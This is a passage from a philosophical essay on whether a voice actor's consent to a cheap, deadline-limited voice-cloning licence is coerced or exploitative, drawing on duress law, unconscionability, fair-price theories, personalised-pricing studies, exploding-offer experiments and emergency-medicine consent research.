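Courts have developed their own test for agreements made under financial pressure. English and American judges once recognised duress only when someone had threatened violence or imprisonment. American courts now recognise economic duress if the other party improperly threatened or pressured the claimant and the claimant had no reasonable alternative. The contract is then voidable, meaning the victim may cancel it or keep it.

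A person's desperation is not enough to make an offer coercive. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art*, the owners of a painting had sold it to secure their safety, but the court refused to undo the sale because the defendant had not caused the duress. In *Totem Marine*, by contrast, the Alaska Supreme Court found economic duress where a company had withheld payment from a contractor it knew to be in dire financial trouble, and had caused that trouble itself.

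Kiener and Patterson agree that hardship alone should not void a contract, but they think courts are wrong to locate the fault in an overpowered will. They borrow a pair of cases from Dougherty. In both, a customer of a struggling nightclub demands that the owner let him into the VIP area, and makes a threat that would cost the club $1,000 in profit if he carried it out. He threatens to stop going in the first case and to spread false rumours in the second. The owner feels the same pressure each time, yet his consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second.

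Kiener and Patterson also reject the requirement that the victim have no reasonable alternative. Suppose a manufacturer needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier, seeing the urgency, demands five times the usual price. Paying and refusing might be about equally ruinous, in which case refusing would be reasonable. They say the supplier still coerces the manufacturer, because what Feinberg calls the coercive burden is high even though the pressure is moderate.

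Their own proposal, contextual disqualification, draws on the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Enforcing a contract means telling someone "you owe this to me", and they argue that saying this requires a certain standing. A party loses that standing if it obtained the agreement without treating the other person as entitled to make up her own mind. They compare such a party to a police officer who tortures a suspect and then cannot use the confession. The victim may insist on the disqualification or waive it, but she loses this choice if she could have protected herself by legal means and didn't.

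What counts as improper pressure depends on the relationship. Experienced businesses may bargain hard with one another, but a trustee may put almost no pressure on a beneficiary. Employers fall in between. When a firm deals with consumers, high-pressure tactics and take-it-or-leave-it offers may be improper even if they would be acceptable between businesses.

Voidability would suit Mara better than automatic invalidity. She could cancel the licence if the rival's $2,000 arrived and keep the $900 if it never did. The proposal's weakness is that it relies mostly on the norms of each relationship, and the machine-part example shows how unclear they can be. The supplier did not cause the breakdown, and businesses are supposed to be free to bargain hard. The fivefold price seems to be the main objection, but an unfair price is a different complaint from duress.

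### Three versions of Mara's case

In the original case, Mara is already short of money when the company makes its offer. Suppose instead that the company caused this. It used to be her largest client, and last month it moved its recording work to other actors so that she would run out of money. It had no contract with her and was free to stop hiring her.

Or suppose the company owes Mara help. Its agreement with freelancers guarantees $900 to anyone who cannot pay the rent. She has asked for the money, and the company's agent replies that she can have it if she licenses her voice by midnight.

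On the original figures, Mara may be under too little pressure for any of these offers to be coercive. To show what difference the company's conduct makes, the table uses a case in which she would lose her home if she missed the rent.

| Theory | The company finds her short | The company made her short | The company owes her help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | No coercion | No coercion | Coercion |
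| Zimmerman | No coercion | Coercion | Unclear |
| Feinberg | Coercion, but consent often valid | Coercion, and consent almost never valid | Coercion, but validity unclear |
| Wertheimer | No coercion | No coercion | Coercion |
| Anderson | Doubtful | More plausible | More plausible |
| Garnett, on subjection | Subjection | Subjection | Subjection |
| Three-part legal test | No duress | Probably no duress | Probably duress |
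| Kiener and Patterson | Depends on the norms | Probably disqualified | Disqualified |

Mara's consent is invalid when the company owes her help. Like the corrupt pharmacist, the company is selling her something that already belongs to her. On the original figures, if it paid what it owed, she would have $900 and a 70% chance of another $2,000, an average total of $2,300. Accepting the company's terms leaves her with $900. She also has no adequate legal remedy, because a lawsuit could not get her the money by midnight.

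Zimmerman has trouble explaining why. In his example, a debtor will repay an old loan only if the lender does an unpleasant job. Zimmerman counts this offer as coercive because the debtor is keeping the lender from having his own money. But Mara, unlike the lender, never had the hardship payment. Whether the company is preventing her from having it or merely failing to give it to her seems to depend on whether she has a right to it, and Zimmerman wanted to explain coercion without appealing to rights.

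Wertheimer's test has the opposite problem when the company itself left her short of money. The company was free to take its work elsewhere, so it violated none of her rights, and it now offers her $900 that it doesn't owe her. By his test, the offer isn't coercive. If the company had ruined her by lying about her to other studios, it would owe her compensation, and his test could take that into account. But it seems wrong that a company can deliberately make someone desperate and then rely on the resulting agreement, as long as every step was lawful.

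The nightclub customer, like the company, threatens only to take his business elsewhere, but he makes his threat openly, so the owner can weigh the loss of a customer against the use of the VIP area. Mara did not know what the company was planning, so she could not weigh her voice against a month's work or look for other clients in time. Kiener and Patterson say that manufacturing distress in order to exploit it disqualifies even a commercial party, although their example is a company that withholds money it owes. Their principle should also cover the company in Mara's case, and she should be able to cancel the licence.

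If the company merely finds the freelancer short of money, the case that her consent is invalid is much weaker. Garnett would say that she is subject to the company's will if her alternative is losing her home, but he does not think this kind of subjection invalidates consent. Kiener and Patterson might disqualify the company from relying on her consent if a freelancer deserves the protection they would give a consumer. Otherwise her acceptance is valid, at least as far as coercion is concerned.

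### What a forecast of need changes

A forecast does not change the baseline for judging an offer. Mara is just as short of money, and the company owes her the same, whether it predicted her need, heard about it from a friend of hers or wrote to her that night by chance. If an offer to someone in need is not coercive when the company does not know about the need, learning about it does not turn the offer into a threat.

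Forecasting can matter more if the company also has some control over Mara's income. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and later offer him a plea bargain. The first has a strong case and thinks of the bargain only after bringing the charge. The second has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the man into a deal. Zimmerman thinks that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, because he created the man's predicament in order to use it. Similarly, the company would be creating Mara's predicament in order to use it if it cancelled her work because a forecast showed she would then sell cheaply, but not if it cancelled the work for ordinary business reasons.

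A predictive system could set such a trap without anybody intending it. If the company let its system decide whom to hire and when to pay them, as well as what to offer, the system might find that actors accept lower offers after a month without work, and start withholding work from the actors whose voices the company wants. Zimmerman's condition refers to intentions, but we could ask instead whether the system would have withheld the work if doing so had made no difference to Mara's acceptance. The company could check by rerunning the search with that effect removed.

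When the company did not cause her shortage, forecasting mainly changes how many people it can reach on a night when they are short of rent. Suppose it contacts 1,000 voice actors once a year, and each is short of rent on three nights a year. If it picks the dates at random, it will reach about eight of them on such a night. If it uses a forecast that is right half the time, it will reach 500. Anderson notes that coercers choose their targets and look for their vulnerabilities, and a forecast makes both easy. If each of the eight acceptances is valid, so is each of the 500, but many more people will have made an important decision when they were least free to refuse.

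The number would matter less if other buyers could make the same forecast. Garnett points out that a worker with two acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer, because he can turn either down. If the rival also knew that Mara's rent was due in the morning, it might make her its own offer before midnight.

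## Can a deal be exploitative and still be consented to?

Even if nobody coerces Mara, $900 may be too little for her voice. People who object to the offer for that reason often call it exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The advantage has to be unfair, because chess players take advantage of each other's mistakes without doing anything wrong.

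Some exploitation harms its victim, as slavery does, but philosophers have written more about deals that leave both sides better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiker who is lost in the desert and meets a man who wants $1,000 for his bottle of water. He seems to exploit her, although the deal leaves her better off than if he had never come along. She is still worse off than if he had charged a fair price. Mara's deal also leaves her better off, by $100 compared with holding out, and whether the company exploits her depends on what a fair price would be.

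### What would a fair price be?

Mara would accept anything above $800, her reservation price, and the company would pay anything up to $2,800. A deal therefore creates a surplus of $2,000 for them to divide. At $900, Mara gets $100 of it, or 5%. An equal split would mean a price of $1,800.

Treating an equal split of the surplus as the standard of fairness gives odd results in the desert. If the hiker values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for the water, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so by that standard she would be exploiting the seller. An equal split also takes each side's desperation as given. If Mara had no trouble with her rent, she would not sell for less than $1,400, the average value of waiting for the rival. An equal split would then give her $2,100, which is $300 more than it gives her with the rent unpaid.

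An older approach is to ask whether the market set the price. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke wrote that a merchant may charge more for corn in a town with a famine than elsewhere, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. Supply and demand across the whole town set the price of corn, but the merchant can charge £5,000 for the anchor because this particular captain is desperate.

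Real markets can be unfair too, so Wertheimer imagines a fairer one. *Are we all exploiters?* (Ferguson, 2020) quotes his standard, that the fair price is what "an informed and unpressured seller would receive from an informed and unpressured buyer". Without the pressure to pay rent, Mara would hold out for at least $1,400. If both buyers bid for her voice at the same time and the rival stopped at $2,000, the company would have to pay slightly more. By either figure, $900 is much too low.

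Ferguson thinks this standard rules out too much. People who spend money gathering information may deserve some return on it, and a man who skipped breakfast may pay more for an apple without being wronged. He suggests that the fair price is instead the one we would find in a just market. It would then matter whether Mara is short of money because a client cheated her or because she planned badly. But bad planning would not excuse every price. A rescuer who demands a stranded traveller's entire savings exploits the traveller, even if the traveller got lost through carelessness.

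Other theories put less weight on the price. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder hold that we exploit people when we profit from dealing with them without making sure their basic needs are met. The $900 would let Mara pay her rent, so the deal might pass this test no matter how little of the surplus she gets. The test misses unfair deals between rich people, such as the sale of a yacht for far less than it is worth. Sample also objects to treating parts of a person as merchandise when they should not be for sale. Some people would include a voice among those parts, and in that case a higher price would not remove the objection.

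Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as a kind of domination, in which someone uses their power over another person to enrich themselves. He describes a man who finds a woman in a pit and will pull her out only if she pays him a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis thinks such a deal can be exploitative even on fair terms. Ferguson replies that if only the price changes and the rescuer asks for a fair fee, it is hard to see how he exploits her. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) make a similar point with a desert café that charges thirsty walkers roughly what other customers pay.

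Vulnerability and price both seem to matter, and Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) combines them, arguing that we must not extract excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. This is the most convincing of these accounts, but we have to apply it carefully when the price comes from a forecast. On average, Mara would be only $100 worse off if she refused $900, and would lose almost nothing if she refused $801. If losing so little meant that she could reasonably refuse, the company could avoid exploiting her by paying her less. We should instead judge her ability to refuse by how bad it would be for her to have no deal. She would miss her rent, which is bad but not disastrous, so the original offer is fairly mild exploitation. It would be serious if she stood to lose her home.

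Ferguson argues that an unfair gain is exploitative only if the person who gains believes that it wrongs the other person, or is at fault for not realising it. He pays the same bus fare every morning, although the ride is worth more to him on days when he teaches. If fairness requires a particular division of the surplus, most of his rides are unfair, sometimes to him and sometimes to the bus company, and nobody can tell which. But a company that has estimated Mara's limit at $800 and its own at $2,800 can see who is getting most of the surplus. If nobody there looks at the figures because the system sets the prices, that ignorance is a poor excuse.

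### How a forecast moves the price

Mara gains when the company is unsure of her limit. Suppose it knows only that a voice actor's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $2,000, and that actors accept any offer above their limit. If it offers $900, it makes $1,900 on each licence, but only 31% of actors accept, so it earns an average of about $594 per actor contacted. Its best offer is $1,600, which three quarters of actors accept. It then makes $1,200 on each licence and earns an average of $900 per actor contacted.

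The table shows how its best offer to Mara falls as it learns more about her.

| What the company knows about Mara's limit | Its best offer | Her share of the $2,000 surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Between $400 and $2,000 | $1,600 | 40% |
| Between $600 and $1,000 | $1,000 | 10% |
| Exactly $800 | $801 | 0.05% |

When the range is narrow, the company pays the top of it, because losing the licence would cost far more than a lower offer could save. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, similarly argues in defence of personalised pricing that stores unsure what a customer would pay often charge less than their best guess, "leaving a cushion". The $100 between Mara's limit and the company's offer is such a cushion, and better forecasts would shrink it. According to *Personalised Pricing* (2025), the more personalised prices become, the more welfare generally shifts from consumers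 to suppliers.

### Who gains from personal prices?

The main argument for individual prices is that they can serve people whom a single price shuts out. When the company offers every actor $1,600, a quarter of them refuse because their limits are higher. With separate offers, it could also license the voice of an actor whose limit is $1,900. If its forecasts were perfect, every actor would sell, and the average surplus per actor would rise from $1,350 to $1,600. But the company would take nearly all of that surplus. The actors' average gain would fall from $450 to about a dollar, and those who had been shut out would gain only that dollar.

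Real forecasts are much less exact, and the evidence on buyers is more favourable. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) used a randomised field experiment and machine learning to set personal prices, then tested those prices in the field. Personal prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Consumers lost overall, but more than 60% were better off.

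Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises a similar finding by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues, who studied Liftago, a taxi platform in Prague where drivers bid for each ride. They used 1.9 million ride requests to estimate how much each rider cared about price and waiting time, then simulated other ways of setting fares. Personal fares left 62.5% of riders better off than uniform fares did, though riders as a group lost 2% to 3%. The riders who cared least about price and waiting lost about half their gains from using the service.

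Replacing drivers' bids with a uniform fare set by the platform did far more damage. It cut riders' gains by a third and drivers' profits by about 75%, while the platform's profits nearly tripled. The researchers conclude that market power is a bigger threat than personal data. Their conclusion is relevant to Mara because she has only one buyer tonight.

In both studies, the customers who gained were mostly those least willing to pay. The CCIA argues that such customers often have lower incomes, so personal prices can make a market more equal. But the effect is reversed for sellers like Mara. The company pays the least to whoever would accept the least, often the person who most needs money. If Mara's rent were already paid, the company would pay her $1,401 under exact pricing instead of $801 for the same voice.

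The closest large body of evidence on sellers concerns Uber drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who volunteered their records. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare. In early 2023 it began setting fares and drivers' pay separately in London, using location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it does not disclose. Over the next year, Uber's median cut rose, and it took as much as 50% of the fare on some trips. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour. Uber has said its cut has been stable for years. The study does not show that Uber based anyone's pay on a forecast of what that driver would accept, and other changes in the market may explain part of the fall in hourly earnings.

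Drivers often cannot see how the fare is divided. In *FairFare* (2025), which pooled drivers' records, drivers guessed that the platform kept 55% of fares, when it actually kept 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. Outsiders can sometimes work out more from market data. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that a monopolist's prices and sales quantities in two periods can be enough to tell whether price discrimination helped or hurt its customers.

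### How can a deal be worse than no deal?

Suppose that $900 is an unfair price. It is still hard to explain why the company may not pay it. The company was free never to contact Mara, and she prefers this deal to none. Wertheimer gave the name "nonworseness claim" to the idea that a voluntary deal which benefits both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, sets out the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true. Applied to Mara, they are:

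1. It is wrong for the company to buy the licence for $900.
2. It is permissible for the company not to deal with her at all.
3. If one option is wrong and another is permissible, one ought to choose the permissible option over the wrong one.
4. It is not true that the company ought to leave Mara alone rather than pay her $900.

If we give the simplest answer, that the deal is not wrong, we have to say the same about much harsher deals. Muñoz borrows an example from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. A stranger will give him the money only if he works in a sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. Bob would rather do that than go blind, but the stranger still seems to wrong him.

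Horton's own answer is that it would also be wrong for the stranger to walk away. He thinks it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when doing so would leave nobody worse off. The stranger could give Bob the $1,000 for a shorter spell of decent work and break even, and the company could pay Mara far more than $900 without losing money. If missing the rent is a significant harm, the company would wrong her by never writing to her. It would also wrong every other struggling actor whose voice it could license without a loss, which makes Horton's view very demanding. Muñoz adds that some exploiters have no way to break even, and their deals still look wrong.

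Mara could reasonably object to the principle that the company ought to leave her alone rather than underpay her. The principle is supposed to protect her, but if the company followed it, she would miss her rent.

Muñoz rejects the third claim. He imagines a collapsing building in which you can save one child or two, and either rescue will crush your arms. You are allowed to save nobody, because the sacrifice is so great. But if you do accept the injury, it is wrong to save only one child when you could save both, even though saving one is no worse than saving none. Similarly, the company's right not to deal with Mara does not give it a right to exploit her.

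This makes the four claims manageable, but it does not explain why exploitation is wrong. The rescuer can save the second child without any further sacrifice, while paying Mara $1,800 would cost the company another $900. Muñoz admits that something more must explain why people may not enrich themselves this way. A natural explanation is a duty that applies only when two parties deal with each other. Under such a duty, the company need not deal with Mara, but if it does, it must give her a fair share.

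### Can Mara waive a fair price?

Mara might be able to release the company from that duty by agreeing to $900. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that valid consent releases the other party from such a duty. He once planned to sell his neighbour an old smartwatch for $20, though it would have fetched about $75 online, and ended up giving it to her. He asks why, if he may sell it for $75 or give it away, he could not validly agree to any price in between. People can also consent to deals that make them worse off, such as buying cigarettes.

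On this view, an unfair deal wrongs someone only if fraud, coercion or severe pressure has already made their consent invalid. An unfair price cannot invalidate consent by itself. Ferguson imagines a well-paid academic who takes an underpaid second job to support an expensive photography hobby. She understands the terms and can easily refuse, so her consent seems valid.

He is right that an unfair price does not invalidate consent. Even if the price is low, Mara can understand what the company may do with her voice and decide whether to allow it. But her agreement may settle less than he thinks. Someone who gives a watch away wants the other person to benefit, whereas Mara wants as much money as she can get. Ferguson replies that a buyer may have no way of knowing whether the seller would have taken more, so whether the buyer wronged the seller would be a matter of luck. The company can hardly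 say this about Mara, because it has estimated the lowest price she would accept and knows she would be glad of more.

Her consent therefore gives the company permission to clone her voice, but she may still have a complaint about the price. If the company got the licence too cheaply by taking advantage of her need, her consent is valid but was wrongfully obtained. The company owes her better terms, but it does not wrong her each time it uses the clone.

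### Unconscionable contracts

Courts can refuse to enforce a bargain that is too unfair, under a doctrine called unconscionability. Ferguson mentions it in connection with duress, but American courts also apply it when nobody has made a threat. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture*, a 1965 case about a store that sold household goods on credit, the court described unconscionability as the lack of a meaningful choice combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. Courts usually look for some of each, and many accept less of one if there is more of the other.

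In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), buyers on welfare had agreed to pay $900, plus heavy credit charges, for a freezer worth about $300. A New York court let them keep it and ruled that they owed nothing beyond the roughly $620 they had already paid. The judge could correct the price without treating the whole sale as invalid.

A similar remedy would suit Mara, but she might not get it. Courts rarely set aside a contract because of its price alone, and her price, $900 for something a rival would buy for $2,000, is less extreme than the freezer's. She could point to the midnight deadline and her rent as evidence that she had little choice. Even then, courts mostly use the doctrine to refuse enforcement or limit a term, not to award the weaker party more money.

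Stricter rules could also leave people like Mara with no deal at all. Wertheimer replies that banning the worst price can sometimes produce a better one, especially when the other side is the only buyer or seller. With a minimum price of $1,400, the company would still make a $1,400 profit on Mara's licence, so it would probably pay. But if it valued another actor's voice at only $1,200, the same rule would stop it from making that actor an offer.

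## What does a deadline do to consent?

Mara's rent is due tomorrow, and the company's offer lapses at midnight. She accepts the $900 only because of both deadlines. If her rent were already paid, she would turn the company down. If the offer stayed open, she could wait for the rival and still have the $900 to fall back on. The company chose the midnight deadline, while her landlord set the rent date for reasons unrelated to her voice.

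### Who sets the deadline?

Some deadlines come from circumstances that neither side can change. A flight leaves at six whether or not a passenger has decided to board, and a stroke keeps damaging the brain while the patient decides about treatment. Someone who asks for an answer in time is telling the other person about a deadline that already exists.

Other deadlines come from the party making the offer. *Defusing the Exploding Offer* (Robinson, 1995) describes a landlord who asks for $900 a month but will accept $850 if the tenant pays a deposit today. The landlord may be about to go away and want the flat filled. A car dealer takes $500 off because a sale today would meet his monthly quota. In a harsher example, a company offers a business student a summer job half an hour into the interview and demands an answer on the spot. Robinson thinks the main purpose is to stop the student from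 comparing employers. This is an exploding offer, one that lapses before the person can learn about the alternatives.

A deadline can also be false. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who infiltrated a firm that sold vacuum cleaners door to door. The firm taught its trainees to say that company policy forbade them to come back. If a salesman would in fact come back, his customer is wrong about what she gives up by waiting.

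It isn't obvious whether Mara's deadline is real. The licence will still be worth $2,800 to the company in the morning, and a system that looks for the most profitable offer may well write to her again. We could find out by checking whether the company usually sends actors another offer on the same terms after they let one lapse. If it does, the deadline is false.

### What does Mara lose?

A short deadline can leave a person too little time to think, take advice or find alternatives, and each of these losses affects consent differently.

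If the deadline leaves Mara too little time to understand the licence, her consent is invalid because she doesn't know what she is agreeing to, as it would be if she had a month and still didn't understand it. But she may also need time to find out what she wants. She could understand every clause by nine o'clock and still not know how she would feel about hearing her voice in an advert she would have refused to record.

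Advice matters most when she cannot judge the terms herself. The licence might last forever or let the company pass the clone on to others, and a lawyer or a union could tell her what such clauses have meant for other actors. She is unlikely to reach either at eleven at night. The company has presumably had its own lawyers read the licence, so a midnight deadline can leave her much less informed than the company is.

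Losing the chance to find alternatives is different, because it can cost Mara money even if she understands everything. Refusing tonight is worth $800 to her on average, so she takes the $900. If the company held its offer open, she would wait. She would have a 70% chance of $2,000 and a 30% chance of falling back on $900, and missing her rent would still cost her $600:

0.7 × $2,000 + 0.3 × $900 − $600 = $1,070

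The deadline costs her $170 on average, even though she chooses rationally. More time to think would have changed her answer only if it had been long enough for the rival to write.

The company gains far more than she loses, because her acceptance tonight is worth $1,900 to it, while an open offer is worth only $570 on average.

How much Mara loses from the deadline also depends on the price. If the company offered more than about $1,143, she would accept at once even if she could wait, so the deadline would cost her nothing. Her complaint about lost alternatives is therefore close to her complaint about the low price. An open offer would insure her against the rival not coming, but the company doesn't control her choice merely by declining to provide that insurance for free.

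### Why do sellers discourage looking around?

Armstrong and Zhou's model explains when such deadlines benefit the side that sets them. In the model, a seller makes an offer to a customer and gains if the customer doesn't look elsewhere. We can apply it to Mara by swapping the roles, since her company is a buyer that makes the offer and gains in the same way.

The customer meets the seller and learns how much the product is worth to her. She could buy an alternative elsewhere, but she has to spend time or money to learn how good it is. In one of the examples, converted to dollars, the product is worth between $0 and $1,800 to her. The alternative would leave her better off by an amount in the same range, and checking it costs $100. The seller's best price is $500.

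If she can come back later and pay the same price, she buys at once only if she gains at least $1,200 by doing so, because the search costs only $100 and might turn up something better. If the offer expires unless she accepts it now, she can search only by giving up the product. The search is worth $900 on average before that cost, so she buys at once if she gains at least $800.

The deadline wins the seller some customers who would otherwise have found something better, but loses some who would have returned after a disappointing search. In this example, the seller's sales and profit stay the same, while customers are about 6% worse off. Exploding offers raise profit when keen customers are more common than lukewarm ones, and generally lower it when keen customers are less common.

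A discount for buying immediately is more reliable. In the example, the seller does best by charging $500 today and about $718 to anyone who comes back. About 70% of its buyers then buy without looking around, compared with 20% when the price stays the same, and its profit rises by 13%.

These results assume that the seller can commit to a later price. If it cannot, it can raise the price when a customer returns, because her return shows that she found no better option. Suppose she expected to pay $500 and the return trip cost her $10. She would have made the trip only if she expected the purchase to beat her alternative by at least $10, so the seller can charge $509 and she will still buy. The same reasoning applies to any price she expected, so the seller always has a reason to charge more. A customer who foresees this never returns, and the outcome is the same as if the seller had made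 an exploding offer.

A customer who puts off buying may also reveal that she isn't very keen, which is a reason to lower the price. When coming back is no trouble, the seller may charge returning customers either more or less. In the example, the seller charges about $452 at first and $515 to those who return.

If Mara lets the offer lapse and the rival hasn't written by the fifth day, she will have missed her rent and have no other buyer. Her reservation price may have fallen from $800 to almost nothing, and the company could work that out, so it would have no reason to offer $900 again. Refusing tonight would be the better choice if she could count on the company to pay more than about $333 on the fifth day, but she has little reason to expect that from a buyer that forecasts her limit. Even if the midnight deadline is a bluff, the company may no longer be willing to pay $900 in the morning.

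Armstrong and Zhou note that some customers believe a seller's claims even when the seller has an incentive to go back on them. Pan and Zhao (2023), in *Commitment and cheap talk in search deterrence*, ran experiments in which sellers could make such claims, and the claims affected whether buyers shopped around. Sellers who could not change their prices later falsely said that their offers would expire, while those who could promised low prices to customers who came back and then charged them more.

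A lie about when an offer ends is a lie about its terms, much like a lie about the price. If the company was willing to keep the $900 offer open for a week, Mara would have waited had she known. Her consent is then in doubt for the same reason a deceived patient's is, no matter how many hours she had to think.

### How do people respond to exploding offers?

*Market Culture* (Niederle and Roth, 2009) studies what exploding offers do to a whole market. In a laboratory, students played five firms hiring from six applicants. A firm and the applicant it hired each earned more if the other was of higher quality. At first nobody knew how good the applicants were. Their scores came out in three stages, so a firm that hired early was partly guessing.

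In one version, firms could make exploding offers and applicants had to stick to what they accepted. In another, all offers stayed open. In a third, firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant who accepted one could later switch to a better firm at a cost of ten cents. Each group played 20 rounds, and the researchers focused on the last five.

When acceptances were binding, nearly every firm made exploding offers, and in all 35 final rounds somebody accepted before the last scores came out. With open offers, 77% of the final rounds had no acceptance until all the scores were known. When people could switch after accepting, 60% of the final rounds had no lasting acceptance made before then.

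Under binding exploding offers, the best applicants ended up, on average, at firms 10% worse than with open offers and 17% worse than with the right to switch. Some middling applicants gained, because good firms had hired them before learning how they would turn out. Total earnings were 93% of the maximum, compared with 96% and 98% in the other versions (leaving out one session in which an applicant never accepted an offer). The deadlines mostly shifted gains from some people to others, and those who had the most to gain from waiting were among the losers.

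Deadlines can also cause resentment. In *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way*, Lau, Bart and colleagues (2014) let participants playing employers choose between making an exploding offer and an extended one. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes an early version of the experiment with 102 MBA students. If the candidate accepted the job, each side got €80. A candidate who turned down an exploding offer had a 50% chance of getting €200 and otherwise got nothing. With an extended offer, the candidate could find out whether the €200 came before deciding. Candidates who accepted then had to either add €40 to the employer's payment or take €40 away, at no cost to themselves.

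The extended offer was worth €140 on average to a candidate who waited. A candidate with an exploding offer could take €80 for certain or a gamble worth €100 on average. Only 32% of candidates accepted the exploding offer, and those who did cut the employer's payment 55% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting an extended offer. An employer whose offer was accepted therefore received €76 on average with the deadline and €112 without it. When a more general group played the game instead of students, candidates cut the payment 39% of the time after exploding offers and 6% after extended ones. Even so, 39% of employers in the student group and 55% in the general group chose exploding offers.

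The candidates who punished their employers had understood a simple game and taken the money they preferred. Their anger suggests that they felt badly treated, not that their acceptance was invalid. Employers have a practical reason to care, since a resentful employee may work less hard or leave. Mara has no such leverage, because once the company has cloned her voice, the clone will perform just as well however she feels about the deal.

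Robinson lists five features of exploding offers. The party making the offer is much more powerful than the party receiving it. It applies heavy pressure, sometimes by treating hesitation as disloyalty. It tries to prevent the other party from comparing offers, and it sticks to an arbitrary deadline despite the hardship this causes. It may also lack good faith, for example by telling a candidate that they are the one it wants when anyone with the same qualifications would do.

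He offers this list as a description. It can't settle when consent is valid, but it helps in judging how the company behaved. The company is more powerful than Mara, and its deadline prevents comparison. It hasn't questioned her loyalty, and it really does want her voice. Whether it is inflexible depends on what its agent says if she asks for more time.

Robinson recommends asking for more time first. If that fails, he suggests the Farpoint Gambit, named after a *Star Trek* episode in which the captain, told to plead guilty or die, pleads guilty "provisionally". A job candidate using it accepts on reasonable conditions that will take longer than the deadline to settle, such as meeting future colleagues. Mara could accept on condition that a lawyer approves the licence. A human recruiter might find a conditional acceptance hard to refuse, but an automated agent may be able to record only a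 yes or no.

### Does haste make consent invalid?

If having too little time were enough to void consent, emergency medicine would largely have to do without consent. Kompanje, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *Informed consent procedures for emergency interventional research*, report that an hour's delay in restoring blood flow after a stroke is associated with a rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the risk of a poor outcome. Doctors who want to test a new treatment have to explain both the treatment and the research, and ask for consent, within that time.

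In *I don't like that, it's tricking people too much…*, Mangset, Førde and colleagues (2008) interviewed 11 stroke patients whom doctors had asked to join a trial of a clot-dissolving treatment. None clearly understood the trial's purpose, and they didn't grasp that their treatment would be chosen at random or that taking part was voluntary. Several thought it immoral to ask patients at all, while others took it as a sign of respect. A patient's agreement is hard to regard as valid if they don't realise they can refuse.

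*Emergency Consent* (Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues, 2019), a larger American study, found that people felt freer than this. The researchers interviewed 176 people who had decided, for themselves or a relative, whether to join a stroke or heart attack trial. Among the 132 who remembered enough to discuss it, 63% of the stroke group and 81% of the heart attack group had decided in less than five minutes. More than 90% said they would have been free to decline, and fewer than 10% had felt pressured. But few could say without prompting that the trial compared treatments. The interviews took place two to three years later on average, and only about a third of the people the researchers sought to interview agreed, so those with unpleasant memories of the trial may be missing.

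More time might not have improved their understanding much. van den Bos, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Patient and proxies’ attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials*, interviewed 23 patients and relatives whom Dutch doctors had asked for consent only after treatment, typically a day later. All but one felt they had had enough time to reflect, but only five knew that the treatment had been chosen at random. The researchers compare their results with Mangset's and suggest that poor understanding may have little to do with timing. However, the day after a stroke is still a hard time to take in information.

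These Dutch trials used deferred consent, in which doctors enrol and treat a patient first and ask later for permission to continue. Kompanje and colleagues report early figures for 742 patients. For 90%, the patient or a relative agreed in writing afterwards. Another 5% died before anyone could ask, and the researchers did not get written consent for the other 6%. Of the 23 people in the interview study, 20 found the procedure acceptable. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) found similar support after a trial of resuscitation for cardiac arrest, in which most patients died. Of 32 survivors and relatives, 26 approved, although seven said they had not been aware of the trial. Support has sometimes been lower. Acceptance of such research in earlier studies mostly ranged from 50% to 90%, according to *Attitudes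 Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness*, a Swedish survey.

Kompanje and colleagues argue that deferred consent can cover only the research that comes after it, because consent means permitting something before it happens. The treatment already given is justified because the patient could not decide in time and waiting would have done harm. Mara's company cannot use this justification, because she is able to decide and nobody would be harmed if the offer stayed open until Friday.

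Emergency medicine shows that haste alone doesn't void consent. A surgeon can explain a burst appendix in two minutes, and a patient who understands that she needs an operation and that it carries some risk can validly agree to it. Kompanje and colleagues list sufficient time as a condition of valid consent, separate from understanding. That makes sense if a person needs time to discover what she wants as well as to learn the facts. The patient with appendicitis probably already knows that she wants to live. Mara may never have thought about whether she wants someone else to have a permanent copy of her voice, so even a few hours may be too short for her.

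### Does it matter why the company chose midnight?

The company set a midnight deadline because its system predicted that Mara would then be likely to say yes. If it had set the same deadline because it had booked a studio for the morning, she would have had the same few hours to think and would have lost the same $170. If her consent would be valid in that case, it is hard to see how the company's different reason could make it invalid.

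The reason for the deadline does affect whether the company treated Mara fairly. In INSEAD Knowledge's report, Neil Bearden, one of the researchers behind the job offer experiments, advises employers to explain their deadlines to candidates. He says an employer who tries might notice that the reason sounds selfish. If the company has a studio booked, it can tell Mara, and she might suggest another date. If it told her that it chose midnight because her rent is due and a better offer may come by Friday, she would probably ask for more money.

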